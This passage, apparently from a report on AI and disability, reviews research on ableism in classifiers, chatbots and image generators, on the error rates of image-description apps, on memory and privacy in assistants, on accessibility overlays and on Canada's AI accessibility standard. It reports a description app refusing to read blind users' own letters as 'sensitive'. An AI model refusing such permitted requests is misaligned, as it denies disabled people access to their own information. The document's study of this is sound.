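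A website could make up for low scores by lowering the cut-off at which it removes a comment. It would catch more ableist comments, but it would also remove more that disabled people consider harmless, because the classifiers rank comments by toxicity differently than disabled people do. The rank correlation between their scores and disabled people's was only 0.36 for Perspective and 0.57 for the best of the three, where 1 would mean an identical order.

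### Cheerful portrayals

A language model can portray disabled people badly without using hostile words. For their 2023 paper *I wouldn't say offensive but...*, Vinitha Gadiraju and colleagues held focus groups in which disabled people discussed a model's responses. Participants described problems including "inspiration porn", which presents disabled people mainly as a source of inspiration for everyone else, and the assumption that disabled people cannot be independent. A toxicity classifier is unlikely to flag either, since both can sound kind.

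Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) measured this cheerfulness in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*. They told three language models to imagine being a person with a disability and write a social media post introducing themselves. The prompts covered disability in general as well as autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy and depression, and asked for posts about topics such as the day's activities or emotions. The researchers compared the resulting 1,080 posts with 1,250 that disabled people had written on Reddit.

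Sentiment analysis software classed between 96% and almost 100% of each model's posts as positive, but 53% of the Reddit posts as negative. Another program found signs of depression in nearly half of the Reddit posts but in none of those by GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, even when the model was meant to write as a person with depression. The models used words such as "grateful", "proud" and "journey" much more often than the Reddit users, who wrote more about pain, doctors, jobs and money.

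This contrast probably exaggerates the difference between the models' portrayals and disabled people's lives. People often go to a disability forum because something has gone wrong, and about one in six of the Reddit posts came from a forum about depression. A request to introduce yourself also invites a more upbeat post than you would write after a bad day. Even so, a model leaves out something essential if its description of depression includes no sign of the condition.

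The models' posts were just as positive when Bombieri and colleagues asked them to write as "a person", without mentioning disability. The two sets of posts differed in content, which a comparison of overall sentiment would miss. Posts written as "a person" had more about careers, travel and food, while those written as disabled people talked about inclusion, strength and struggle. Words typical of the disabled characters were also more often linked to negative emotions, at 39% compared with 21%.

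Bombieri and colleagues think the cheerfulness is a side effect of correcting the models for bias. Developers commonly train a model on people's ratings of its answers and add safeguards against offensive output. If raters and safeguards penalise anything negative about a marginalised group, the model may learn to default to praise. This is plausible, but the study did not test it. A good test would compare the same model before and after this training. The models wrote cheerfully about everyone, so the cause may also be a more general training to sound pleasant.

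A developer who accepts this criticism still has to decide what the models should write instead. Training them until 53% of their posts were negative would bring them in line with the Reddit sample, but it would also make chatbots associate disability with misery. Bombieri and colleagues point out that one disabled person may like being described as resilient while another finds it disrespectful. They prefer systems that adapt to the individual. That might work for a chatbot that knows its user, but not for a newspaper or school that needs one description for all its readers.

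In *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini play four characters working on a group task. One character was autistic in each simulation, and each of the four had that role in 30 simulations. The researchers interviewed the characters afterwards. The model tended to describe the autistic character as struggling and not fitting in, and the others as responsible for accommodating them.

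Park and colleagues propose building models around the "double empathy problem", the idea that autistic and non-autistic people have difficulty understanding each other. Research has found that non-autistic people often misread autistic people's expressions and intentions, which supports part of this idea. But in the simulations, one model played all four characters, so the results reflect the model's assumptions about autism rather than how real groups behave. Some autistic people may also want a model to recognise that they need support. A developer who replaced one account of autism with another would still be choosing for autistic people, even if the new account was better.

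### Wheelchairs and dark rooms

Image generators represent disability more narrowly than chatbots do. Kelly Avery Mack and colleagues showed generated pictures to focus groups for their 2024 study, *They Only Care to Show Us the Wheelchair*. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024), by another team, tested the complaint in that title on a larger scale and reported that nearly every picture for the prompt "a person with a disability" contained a wheelchair.

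In *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026) tested 17 image models, including commercial ones from Google and OpenAI. They wrote 352 prompts, such as "Photo of a disabled Person reading a book", and generated 20 pictures per prompt with each model, nearly 120,000 in all. Software sorted the pictures into ten clusters by appearance. The published percentages imply that the two clusters dominated by wheelchairs contained almost three-quarters of the pictures of a "disabled" person. In the United States, fewer than half of disabled adults have a mobility impairment, and many of those do not use a wheelchair.

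The people in the pictures were also older. Another AI model, which estimated their age, sex and race, identified older white women about 11 times as often in pictures of a "disabled" person as in pictures whose prompts mentioned no disability. The ratio may be so large partly because image models seldom show older women unless prompted to. Pictures of blind people often included blindfolds, which blind people do not normally wear.

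Developers often use CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to check whether a picture fits its prompt. In Lichtenberg and colleagues' test, the clusters with wheelchairs and blindfolds scored highest for matching the disability named in the prompt. Pictures of people with sensory disabilities studying or exercising scored lower. CLIP gives higher scores to pictures in which the disability is easy to recognise, and the easiest way to achieve that is to use a stereotype. A developer who selected pictures by this score would therefore make the stereotyping worse.

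One technical fix is a negative prompt, which lists what the model should leave out. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* suggests using one to remove the wheelchair and emphasise the person's face. This could help when a wheelchair fills the picture and the person hardly matters. But if a generator dropped wheelchairs from every picture, wheelchair users would disappear, and many of the remaining people would show no sign of disability. The complaint in Mack's title is about showing *only* the wheelchair, so a better fix would vary the disabilities across a set of pictures and show wheelchair users doing things.

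Benchmarks also have gaps. Lichtenberg and colleagues left out cognitive and intellectual disabilities because they are harder to see in a picture. That makes sense for software that can only count what is visible, but it leaves people with these disabilities out of the test as well as most of the pictures. Cognitive disabilities are the most common type among American adults.

Automatic scores can also differ from human judgements. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, compared Stable Diffusion XL, which has few safeguards, with OpenAI's DALL·E 3, which has many. They used each model to generate 300 pictures of people with depression, anxiety or bipolar disorder. Software classed the overall mood as negative in 99% of Stable Diffusion's pictures and 88% of DALL·E's. But when three people compared pairs of pictures, one from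 each model, they chose DALL·E's as the more negative in 66 of 93 judgements.

The software seems to have relied heavily on facial expressions, while the human viewers could also see that DALL·E had placed people alone in dark rooms. Tian and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's efforts to make its pictures more varied may have added these details and so strengthened the stereotype. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show that these efforts were responsible. One viewer accounted for much of the result, choosing DALL·E's picture 27 times out of 31, while the other two had only a slight preference. None of the three was disabled, so the study cannot show whether people with depression would find the dark rooms insulting or accurate.

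### Two verdicts on AI explanations

Phutane and colleagues also asked four language models to rate how ableist each of their 200 comments was, and asked disabled and non-disabled people to do the same. These are the average ratings out of ten.

| Rater | 175 ableist comments | 25 other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 8.2 | 3.6 |
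| GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | 7.7 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 7.3 | 3.2 |
| Gemini Flash (Google) | 5.5 | 1.8 |

Llama's average score for the ableist comments was close to disabled people's, but its scores for individual comments could still differ sharply from theirs. One comment warned that a common word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Disabled people rated it 1.3 for ableism, while Llama rated it 6.0 and Claude 6.6. A moderator who followed the models' scores might remove a complaint about ableism. Only the human raters received definitions of toxicity and ableism, which may account for some of the gap. All four models are several generations old.

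The models did worst on insults that sound like compliments. Disabled people rated the toxicity of "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" at 9.7 on average, while GPT-4 rated it 3.8. Out of context, many people would take this remark as friendly, but someone who has been told it repeatedly may hear a stranger dismissing her difficulties and telling her how to feel about them.

Another 40 disabled people then judged the models' explanations of why comments were ableist. They appreciated that some were concise and identified common types of ableism, but found many vague, clinical and judgemental. One participant described them as "condemnation with no explanation". They also disliked it when Llama called a comment "not ableist, but potentially condescending", because they considered condescension ableist.

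Disabled people's own explanations were more specific. In response to a comment that blind people cannot have migraines triggered by light, Claude said the comment showed a misunderstanding of disability, which could be said of almost any comment in the collection. A disabled participant explained that many people who are legally blind still have some sight. Other participants compared ableist remarks with racist or sexist ones, or answered an intrusive question by asking it back.

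*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) reports a much more favourable result for AI. The researchers used GPT-4o to write seven short stories, each about a person with a different type of disability, and checked with disabled people that the stories contained subtle ableism. In one, a blind woman makes coffee and feels "a sense of accomplishment". Another 110 disabled people marked the phrases they found ableist, explained why and rewrote the sentences. The researchers merged the participants' notes into one set of annotations per story, and had GPT-4o produce another set on its own.

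They then showed both sets to just over 100 other disabled people. Participants agreed with about 72% of the annotations in each set. When asked to choose, 44% preferred the AI's annotations, 23% preferred the human ones and 33% had no preference. Participants liked the AI's plain language and the way its corrections followed from its explanations. They found the human annotations more empathetic and closer to real experience, but also wordy and sometimes inconsistent.

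These results are compatible, because someone can find an explanation cold and still prefer it to a muddled one. Phutane and colleagues' participants judged AI explanations on their own or against each other, while those in the later study compared an AI's notes with notes from people.

The human notes also lacked much of what the earlier participants had found missing from the AI's. Smith and colleagues told their annotators to write "like a spell checker would", without using "I" or giving personal examples. GPT-4o then drafted merged versions of the notes, which the researchers edited against the originals. Because each set combined several people's comments, some explanations and corrections unsurprisingly did not match. The study therefore compared an AI's notes with an AI-assisted summary of disabled people's impersonal notes. It doesn't show that disabled readers would prefer an AI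 to a disabled editor writing in their own voice.

Participants in the earlier study knew they were reading AI explanations, which may also have led some to judge them more harshly. Participants in the later study believed that AI had written both sets. This removed that bias, but it also meant that nobody could value the human notes for having been written by disabled people.

The studies also differed in purpose and instructions. The earlier study used comments aimed at disabled people, and a neutral tone can seem to play down the harm of such comments. The later one was about editing a story, and most writers want an editor to be clear and calm. GPT-4o was also told to explain each problem in detail, using instructions refined by trial and error, whereas the earlier models had to give scores and a short reason. An AI might therefore be useful for a first check of a press release but a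 poor choice for explaining to someone why a stranger's comment hurt.

Some participants thought the AI went too far even when editing. A Deaf participant objected that it had weakened a story by removing the mention of the character's Deafness. Several people in the mental health group complained that softer words hid what people go through. The cheerful posts had the same faults, and here the AI introduced them in edits meant to remove ableism.

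### What lived experience can establish

Disabled people's testimony is the best evidence of how a remark or a picture affects them. It can also reveal faults that no benchmark was designed to measure. For example, a sentiment score doesn't detect condescension in a compliment, and a count of wheelchairs in images doesn't show that the people using them are pictured doing nothing. Once disabled people have pointed out a fault, engineers can often measure it, as they did after Mack's focus groups.

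Testimony is weaker evidence of how often something happens and why. A focus group can object to seeing too many wheelchairs, but somebody has to generate thousands of pictures to find out whether wheelchairs appear in half of them or nearly all. A disabled reader also cannot tell from a cheerful post whether safety training made it cheerful. Some testimony includes factual claims that others can check, such as that many blind people have some sight. A website could use that correction whoever made it, but it might never have come up if nobody had asked a blind person or a specialist.

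Having a disability does not make someone an expert on ableist language. Several of Smith and colleagues' participants had not noticed anything wrong with the stories until they read the annotations, and one recognised that they could be ableist "without even realizing it". The participants may have learned something true, but they may also have deferred to a confident explanation. This is a risk when disabled people read fluent AI-generated explanations of what should offend them.

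Disabled people also disagree with one another about what is ableist. Smith and colleagues measured how consistently their annotators judged the same sentences, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Scores ranged from 0.18 for the story about reduced mobility to 0.40 for the one about intellectual or learning disabilities. The researchers had chosen all seven stories because they contained ableism, but in two of the seven groups no more than half the participants thought the story as a whole was ableist.

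With this much disagreement, the rule for combining opinions can determine whether a phrase counts as ableist. About a third of the participants who read the coffee story (roughly five of 15) thought the blind woman's "sense of accomplishment" was ableist. The phrase would pass under a majority rule. But the human annotations included any phrase that two people had flagged for a similar reason, so they could contain objections that almost no one else in the group shared. A low threshold protects minorities among disabled people but risks correcting language that most of them accept.

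A writing tool could tell the writer that some blind readers find a phrase patronising, suggest two alternatives and let the writer choose, which is close to what many participants wanted. A moderator has fewer options because a comment either stays up or comes down. The website could still keep different groups' ratings separate, so that a remark about deaf people does not stay up just because hearing people with other disabilities found it harmless.

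This would have been difficult in Phutane and colleagues' study. Disabled participants gave 1,300 ratings across 200 comments, or six or seven per comment. About 15% of these participants were deaf or hard of hearing, so if the researchers distributed the comments at random, an insult aimed at deaf people would have had about one such rater on average. The ratings reflect the views of a mixed group of disabled people, which makes them useful for judging the models overall but unreliable for judging a comment about one particular disability.

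Small samples give imprecise estimates. If five of 15 randomly chosen blind people object to a phrase, the true proportion among all blind people could plausibly be anywhere between about 12% and 62%. The participants were also not chosen at random. Smith and colleagues recruited only people with a degree and some training in diversity or disability, and both studies recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online surveys. People with severe intellectual disabilities, or who need help to communicate, are unlikely to be well represented there.

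The alternatives have the same limits. Three non-disabled viewers are no more representative than 15 blind ones, and a classifier reflects the opinions of the people who labelled its training data, whose disabilities may not have been recorded. In Phutane and colleagues' study, non-disabled people rated the ableist comments about a point lower than disabled people did. A developer who ignores disabled raters because they disagree does not avoid bias, since the model will still reflect someone's views.

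Collecting disabled people's judgements also gives them less authority than it may seem to. Phutane and colleagues have published more than 800 explanations by disabled people and suggest training models on them, which could make AI explanations warmer and more specific. But the company that trained the model would still choose whose ratings to include, how many objections are enough to flag a comment, and what happens to flagged comments. Under disability justice, disabled people would make those choices and would need a fair way to settle their own disagreements.

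Nobody yet knows how well these findings apply outside the United States. All of Phutane and colleagues' disabled participants lived there and spoke fluent English, and Smith and colleagues used a definition of ableism from a disability organisation in Chicago. Hutchinson and colleagues took their lists of recommended phrases from American organisations and warned that other languages and cultures may have different norms. Disabled people's preferences can vary by country. For example, people who stutter in China were much more willing than those in the United States to let companies use their recordings. About 80% of disabled people live in poorer countries, according to Phutane and colleagues, so if a company trained a worldwide moderation system on American ratings, most of the disabled people it affected would have had no say in those ratings.

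## AI as an access tool: image descriptions, chat assistants and privacy

Many disabled people rely every day on the same kinds of models that stereotype them. Phone apps read letters aloud and describe rooms to blind people, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT explain things, make plans and rewrite text. In *The AI Quagmire*, Silverman, Whistler and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,735 American adults for the American Foundation for the Blind, a charity, between July and October 2025. All used AI at least occasionally, 1,070 were disabled, and 72% had at least a bachelor's degree.

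The survey can therefore show how disabled people use AI, but not how many do. In a British survey by Euan's Guide, a charity that publishes reviews of disabled access, only 9% of disabled people actively used AI, and 63% knew nothing about it or had only heard of it in passing.

### What disabled people use it for

Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, examined the 622 people in the American survey who used AI to describe images, 290 of them blind or with low vision. Of those 290, 93% used it to read text, 78% to describe photos, and 76% to identify things such as the contents of a can. Just over half used it every day, compared with 9% of sighted users.

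*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 20 blind and low-vision people spent two weeks using an app that described their photos and answered questions about them. A Paralympic athlete checked that her guide dog was still near her treadmill. A potter asked how his clay pieces would look to sighted people. A man who was moving house photographed his boxes and asked where a particular one was. These people wanted particular facts that touch and hearing could not easily give them, which counts against Bennett and Keyes's worry in 2019 that such apps treat vision as the superior sense.

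The app used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 92% of its first descriptions contained no invented details. In the team's earlier diary study, which used an older captioning model, only 32% of descriptions received the top score for accuracy. The two studies scored accuracy differently, but the improvement is too large for scoring alone to explain. It came from technical work on the models.

Neurodivergent students used chat assistants to stay focused and organised, according to the American Foundation for the Blind's *Select Uses and Benefits of AI*. One disabled student, who had trouble concentrating, used AI to break assignments into small steps and liked having a tutor "who never tires of helping explain something to me". At work, disabled people were roughly twice as likely as others to use AI for descriptions or captions. But 44% of people who used AI at work said it made their job harder, and disabled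 people were about as likely as others to say so.

About 9% of disabled participants had tried AI for therapy. Some felt less judged by a chatbot than by a person. But when one participant complained to a chatbot about chronic health problems and disabilities, it asked whether they had heard of the "death positivity movement". Of the people who had tried both AI and human therapy, 43% found AI less helpful and 29% found it more helpful.

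### How often the answers are wrong

In the diary study, participants asked follow-up questions in about two-thirds of their uses, and the app did much worse on these than on first descriptions. The researchers judged that 549 of the questions could be answered from the photo.

| Result | All 549 questions | 156 questions about text |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, or correct but incomplete | 63% | 41% |
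| Partly or wholly false | 22% | 35% |
| Refused, ignored or failed | 15% | 24% |

Excluding questions that got no answer, 26% of the app's answers contained something false, as did 46% of its answers about text. Many of the mistakes were small and plausible, such as a wrong cooking time, a wrong address, or a dose of 100 mg instead of 200 mg. When one man asked whether there was blue mould on his cheese, the app answered that there was none, but a friend could see it.

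Participants still rated the app's answers 3.8 out of 5 for trust. The version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024, so these figures don't show how often current apps make mistakes. All the participants were experienced users, and beginners might have asked less precise questions or taken worse photos.

The app also sometimes refused to read letters because the model treated them as sensitive, yet it read another participant's salary letter in full. Developers presumably intend such refusals to protect privacy, but here they kept blind people from reading their own post and pushed them towards showing it to someone else.

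Blind people's photos can also be hard for a model to interpret. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 1,859 photos of household products taken by blind people. They used only photos in which human annotators could identify the product. An answer counted as correct only if it got the product, brand and variety right.

| Model | Clear photos | Flawed photos | Photos with several flaws |
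|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 74.9% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 95.7% | 71.7% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B (Meta) | 86.1% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Molmo 72B (Allen Institute for AI) | 86.8% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

The usual flaws were blur, bad framing and rotation. A company that tested GPT-4.1 only on clear photos would report an accuracy of 98%. A fairness audit could miss the problem too. If an auditor gave the model the same photo twice, described first as a sighted user's and then as a blind user's, the model would probably do equally well both times. Blind users get worse results because more of their photos are blurred or off-centre.

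Training on more flawed photos should help, just as training on disabled people's recordings improved speech recognition. Apps could also do more to help people take a good photo. In Garg and colleagues' survey of 86 blind and low-vision people, two-thirds of those who answered the question called this the hardest part. Microsoft's Seeing AI beeps to guide users towards a barcode, but 27 people had mixed or negative experiences with this feature and only 14 had positive ones. Be My AI can tell users that a photo is poor, but one respondent objected that "you have to tell someone how to fix it", since many people blind from birth have never learned how photos work.

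Even a correct description may be useless if it assumes the listener can see. *VIABench* (2026), which tests models on videos from blind people, found that open models, whose code or weights anyone can download, tended to give instructions that only a sighted person could follow. Some also described a faulty escalator to a user on an ordinary staircase, while the commercial models recognised the stairs.

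### Why a blind user may not notice

One participant in the American survey asked an AI tool for the directions on a tube of skin medication. The tool told them to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The mistake was obvious because the tube contained no tablets. But if the tool had said to apply the medication four times a day instead of twice, the participant would have had no reason to doubt it.

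Of the blind and low-vision people who used descriptions, 21% said a mistake had hurt them or made their life harder, compared with 9% of sighted users. Blind people use the software far more often, so this difference does not show that any one description is riskier for them. Hanuschock and Silverman also point out that blind people may use it for more important things, such as medical and financial documents.

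Blind people check image descriptions in several ways. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) lists using their other senses, taking another photo from a different angle, trying a second app, and asking a sighted person.

Checking a label with a second app is a weaker test than it seems. Seeing AI, Be My AI and ChatGPT, three of the most popular tools among Garg and colleagues' respondents, all used similar OpenAI models. Two of them could misread a blurred label in the same way, and the user would take their agreement as confirmation. If two apps each misread one label in four and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong about only one label in 16, but apps that use similar models could both be wrong more often.

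Asking a sighted person for help takes time and means giving up some privacy. More than half of Garg and colleagues' respondents rarely or never asked one to check a product description, and 45% usually relied on AI alone to read medicine labels. One respondent's AI tool identified canned pears as canned peaches. The respondent's husband is very allergic to peaches, so if the tool had instead identified peaches as pears, he could have eaten them and needed treatment.

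Disabled people in the American survey rated AI descriptions as more accurate than other users did, but AI captions as less accurate. The American Foundation for the Blind's *Harms of AI in Various Contexts* suggests that disabled people notice mistakes in captions more easily. That is plausible, but about nine in ten of the disabled caption users could hear and compare the captions with the speech, so their ratings are poor evidence of how many mistakes deaf people catch.

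Software could make checking easier if the checks don't require sight. Some AI systems explain an answer by highlighting part of the picture, which doesn't help a blind user. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) describes a better approach, in which blind people explored a picture by touch, layer by layer, and became more sceptical of AI mistakes. The prototype in *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026) answers questions about scientific documents and identifies the part of the document behind each answer. Its developers acknowledge that they have not shown this to be a practical way for a blind reader to check the answers.

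### Access tools that are not accessible

A tool can provide access without being accessible itself. An app might describe photos accurately but have a camera control that a screen reader announces only as "button". A blind person would then need sighted help to start using it.

Chat assistants can be difficult to use with a screen reader, which normally reads whatever part of the page the user moves to. When an answer appears elsewhere on the page, the screen reader stays silent unless the developer has marked that area to be announced. Fable, a company that tests products with disabled people, quoted a screen reader user who had found this fault in chatbots from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. The quotation dates from when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, so current products may behave differently, but developers should test for this fault.

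Even if a screen reader announces new text, it may read a chat assistant's answer in fragments when the answer arrives a few words at a time. A good test would have screen reader users ask a question, hear the whole answer once, return to a particular line and find every control without a mouse. Developers would need to repeat the test after updates. One survey participant found it "extremely stressful" when an update changed how their screen reader and voice assistant worked.

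In the survey, 10% of disabled people and 4% of others reported barriers in learning to use AI, including inaccessible videos and training that required a mouse. Driverless taxis could be especially valuable to people who cannot drive, but they also had accessibility problems. Of the 35 blind and low-vision people who had ridden in a driverless vehicle, 49% called the ride fully accessible, compared with 75% of sighted riders. Some blind and low-vision riders had trouble finding the car or could not use its screens.

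Blind applicants can't always rely on access tools to get through inaccessible automated job tests. One blind contractor had to take an English test that warned against having other applications open, so they closed their screen reader and hired a friend to click the buttons. Another blind applicant had to answer questions about pictures and asked ChatGPT what was in them, but its descriptions kept changing. The applicant thought this might be why they didn't get the job. If the employer had supplied written descriptions, it could have checked them beforehand, and every blind applicant would have had the same information.

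### Telling an assistant about a disability

Chat assistants are often more useful to people who tell them about their access needs. Several now have a memory that carries information from one conversation into later ones. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled Americans about what they tell these assistants and what happens to the information afterwards.

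The researchers used contextual integrity, a theory of privacy from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It describes a flow of information by its content, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, and the terms of sharing. A flow violates privacy if it breaks the norms of the setting in which the person shared the information. A patient who tells a pharmacist about her multiple sclerosis expects the pharmacist to discuss it with her doctor. The pharmacist would violate her privacy by telling her employer, even if she had never treated her illness as a secret.

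Participants often told an assistant what they needed without naming a diagnosis. One blind person mentioned using a screen reader and asked for answers without asterisks, which a screen reader may read aloud. Another participant asked for outings suitable for a wheelchair but never named the condition that made one necessary. That participant did the same with their employer, who had not asked for a diagnosis in five and a half years.

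Describing a need instead of naming a diagnosis makes practical sense as well as protecting privacy. An assistant can directly follow an instruction to avoid stairs, but if given only a diagnosis, it has to work out the consequences, which vary from person to person. Participants named a diagnosis mainly for medical questions, or when they expected the assistant to know what it implied. But one participant with spinal muscular atrophy, who cannot stand, had told an assistant about the condition and still got a warning not to stand up too quickly.

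Whether people told an assistant more than they would tell another person depended on who they thought was receiving the information. Six participants found it easier to share personal details with an assistant than with a person, because the assistant needed the facts and would not judge them. Taxi drivers had cancelled rides after one blind participant told them about being blind. Three others were thinking mainly about the company that stores the conversations, so they disclosed less. One of them said they could be careful because they had a sighted spouse and a paid visual interpreter.

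Seven participants welcomed memory, which saved them from explaining themselves again. For someone who types slowly, that is an accessibility feature. But stored facts also came back where they did not belong, in three ways:

- The assistant applied a fact too widely. After one participant mentioned that carers helped them in the morning, every reminder to drink water came with advice to have a carer loosen the bottle cap, even when no carer was there.
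- It attached a fact to the wrong person. A participant who did research for clients found that the assistant had recorded them as working for organisations they had no connection with.
- It carried a fact from one part of life into another. A participant who asked where to have dinner with a friend heard that the restaurants did not fit their diet, which they had discussed only with a separate nutrition assistant.

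In terms of contextual integrity, memory changes the conditions on which people share information, because the assistant can use a fact they gave for one task in any other. Participants were more comfortable when a stored fact was relevant to the new question, and one also wanted the assistant to explain why it mentioned the fact.

Taheri, who is disabled and conducted the interviews, suggested a control on each message to set whether the assistant should remember it. Of the eight people who discussed the idea, four declined it. One of the four, who already kept separate accounts for work, personal life and a hobby, explained that they could not know in advance when a fact would become relevant. Five participants liked the idea of seeing what the assistant had stored, and one of them also wanted to set an expiry date for it.

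The study had only 12 participants, most of them experienced with technology, so it cannot show how common these experiences are. It does identify faults that developers could fix. For instance, an assistant could check each suggestion against the user's stated needs before showing it, which should prevent advice to stand up or take a walk. That technical fix would not change what the company does with the information.

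### Who may see a private document

The American survey asked people who used AI descriptions whether they would rather have AI or a human read them a sensitive document. If the tool neither saved nor shared the images, 60% preferred AI. If the images went to a technology company, 17% of disabled users and 28% of other users preferred AI. Silverman and colleagues report that among blind and low-vision users, the share preferring AI was 60% in the first case and 16% in the second.

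Hanuschock and Silverman contrast this with the common assumption that disabled people will give up privacy to get access. However, the question was hypothetical, with a human reader as the alternative. Someone who lives alone and needs to read a letter tonight may use an app they would not otherwise choose.

Either AI or a human reader can be the more private option, depending on the kind of privacy involved. In Garg and colleagues' survey, 56% of respondents would mostly use AI alone when personal privacy mattered most, for example to avoid being embarrassed in front of someone. When data privacy mattered most, 47% would mostly rely on a human. One respondent called the choice a "catch-22", since a company may store the photo and a person may copy down the details.

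Software that runs entirely on the user's device would avoid both risks. But when Garg and colleagues tested models in 2025, the two that people could run on their own machines, Llama and Molmo, identified fewer than half of the products in flawed photos. These models also needed two workstation graphics cards, which have far more computing power than a phone. At the time, blind users had to choose between the more private models and the more accurate ones, though smaller models may have improved since.

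### Technoableism and disability dongles

Ashley Shew, a disabled philosopher of technology at Virginia Tech, criticises "technoableism" in her 2023 book *Against Technoableism*. She uses the word for the attitude of technology enthusiasts who claim to empower disabled people but treat disability as a problem to eliminate. Shew uses assistive technology herself, and she mainly objects to the stories people tell about it and to who gets to tell them.

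This criticism doesn't apply well to description apps, which don't try to cure blindness and which blind people use for their own purposes. It applies better to the idea that everyone should want to do everything alone. More than half of Garg and colleagues' respondents would mostly ask a human for help when safety mattered most, or to find a product in a shop. Jang, Carrington and Begel (*From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, 2026) reviewed 90 papers on assistive technology and social life and found that researchers often equated autonomy with independence. They propose asking whether disabled people get to decide, as well as whether they can do a task alone.

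By that standard, the same software can be welcome in one setting and harmful in another. A deaf person can choose to switch on automatic captions for a video, but an employer takes that choice away if it offers them in place of the human captioner an applicant asked for, as D.K. says Intuit did to her. In the American survey, 67% of disabled caption users thought human captions were better. If an employer cited AI captions as a reason to stop paying for human captioners, that would be a good example of technoableism.

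The disabled designer Liz Jackson coined the term "disability dongle" in 2019 for a well-meant, elegant but useless solution to a problem that disabled people did not know they had. Gloves that translate sign language are a common example. Description apps are not dongles, since half of the blind people who use them do so every day. The survey would be less likely to include products that people tried and abandoned, because it recruited people who use AI.

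Taheri's control for each message was closer to a disability dongle, at least for the four people who declined it. Her own disability did not guarantee that others would want her design, but she asked them before anyone built it.

An AI description app can also distract from a better solution. Some pharmacies attach a radio tag to medicine containers, and a small device reads the label aloud, so the patient does not have to take a photo or rely on a model to identify the dose. Some of Garg and colleagues' respondents had turned to this system, or to other people, after AI mistakes. Description apps are still valuable for the many packages without tags, but they are a poor reason for a pharmacy not to provide tags.

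### Accessibility overlays

An accessibility overlay is software meant to make a website easier for disabled people to use. The website's owner usually adds it by pasting in a line of code. The overlay changes each page in the visitor's browser but leaves the website's own code as it was. It may offer larger text or stronger contrast, and some overlays use AI to describe images and guess what unlabelled buttons do.

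Suppose an online shop has a button with a picture of a bin and no label. A screen reader announces it only as "button". An overlay might label it "remove item" when it actually empties the whole basket. A blind customer has no easy way to check that label. The shop's developers know what the button does and could label it correctly in a few words.

Overlays can also interfere with the screen readers and settings that disabled people already use. The website's owner chooses and pays for the overlay, so a vendor can succeed by persuading businesses that it works, even if disabled visitors disagree. Blind people can delete a description app they dislike, but they cannot remove an overlay from a shop's website.

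In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, announced a settlement with accessiBe, one of the best-known overlay companies. The company had advertised that its AI-powered product, accessWidget, could make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard. The commission alleged that this claim was false because the product failed to make basic elements such as menus, headings, tables and images accessible. It also alleged that accessiBe had presented reviews as independent without disclosing its connections to the reviewers.

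AccessiBe agreed to pay $1 million, and the commission made its order final that April. The order bars the company from claiming without evidence that its automated products can make a website meet the guidelines. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on whether the allegations were true.

Defenders of overlays can say that many small businesses would otherwise do nothing, and that larger text or a rough image description today is better than a website rebuild that never happens. That is a fair argument for using an overlay as a temporary aid, if disabled people have tested it on the site and can switch it off, but not for selling it as a replacement for accessible design. AI could also help developers find missing labels and correct them in the website's own code, where someone who knows what each button does can check the result before customers rely on it.

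The commission's case was about advertising, so its order protects the businesses that buy overlays more directly than the disabled people who encounter them. It does not ban overlays or require any website to become accessible.

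## Canada's standard for accessible and equitable AI: turning the critique into requirements

Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), also known as CAN-ASC-6.2, turns much of the critique into the practical instructions that engineers may find missing from Bennett and Keyes's call for justice. It lists what an organisation has to do before and while it uses AI that affects disabled people, from paying them to test a system to switching it off. Its definition of AI covers machine learning as well as the fixed rules used to compute support budgets in Australia and Arkansas.

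### Who wrote it and whom it binds

According to the Inclusive Design Research Centre's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems Standard*, Treviranus's research centre prepared the draft standard. She chaired the committee that wrote the final version. Its 17 members included people from Adobe, Statistics Canada, the product-testing company Fable and the European Disability Forum, which represents disabled people's organisations across Europe. OCAD University, where Treviranus is a professor, gives the release date as 3 December 2025.

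Accessibility Standards Canada, a federal body, generally requires at least 30% of the experts on each committee to be disabled people, which is at least six on a committee of 17. Another 30% come from groups such as Indigenous people, women and visible minorities. The agency's launch announcement, *Canada releases world's first standard on accessible and equitable AI*, describes the committee as "primarily" disabled people and members of "equity-deserving groups", but does not give separate figures. Six disabled members and five non-disabled women would fit that description, so the announcement doesn't show that disabled people were in the majority.

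Committee members are volunteers, but the Government of Canada (2021) promises in a recruitment leaflet to compensate disabled members whom no organisation is paying. Without this compensation, disabled people with salaried jobs in the field would find it much easier to take part than those who have no such job.

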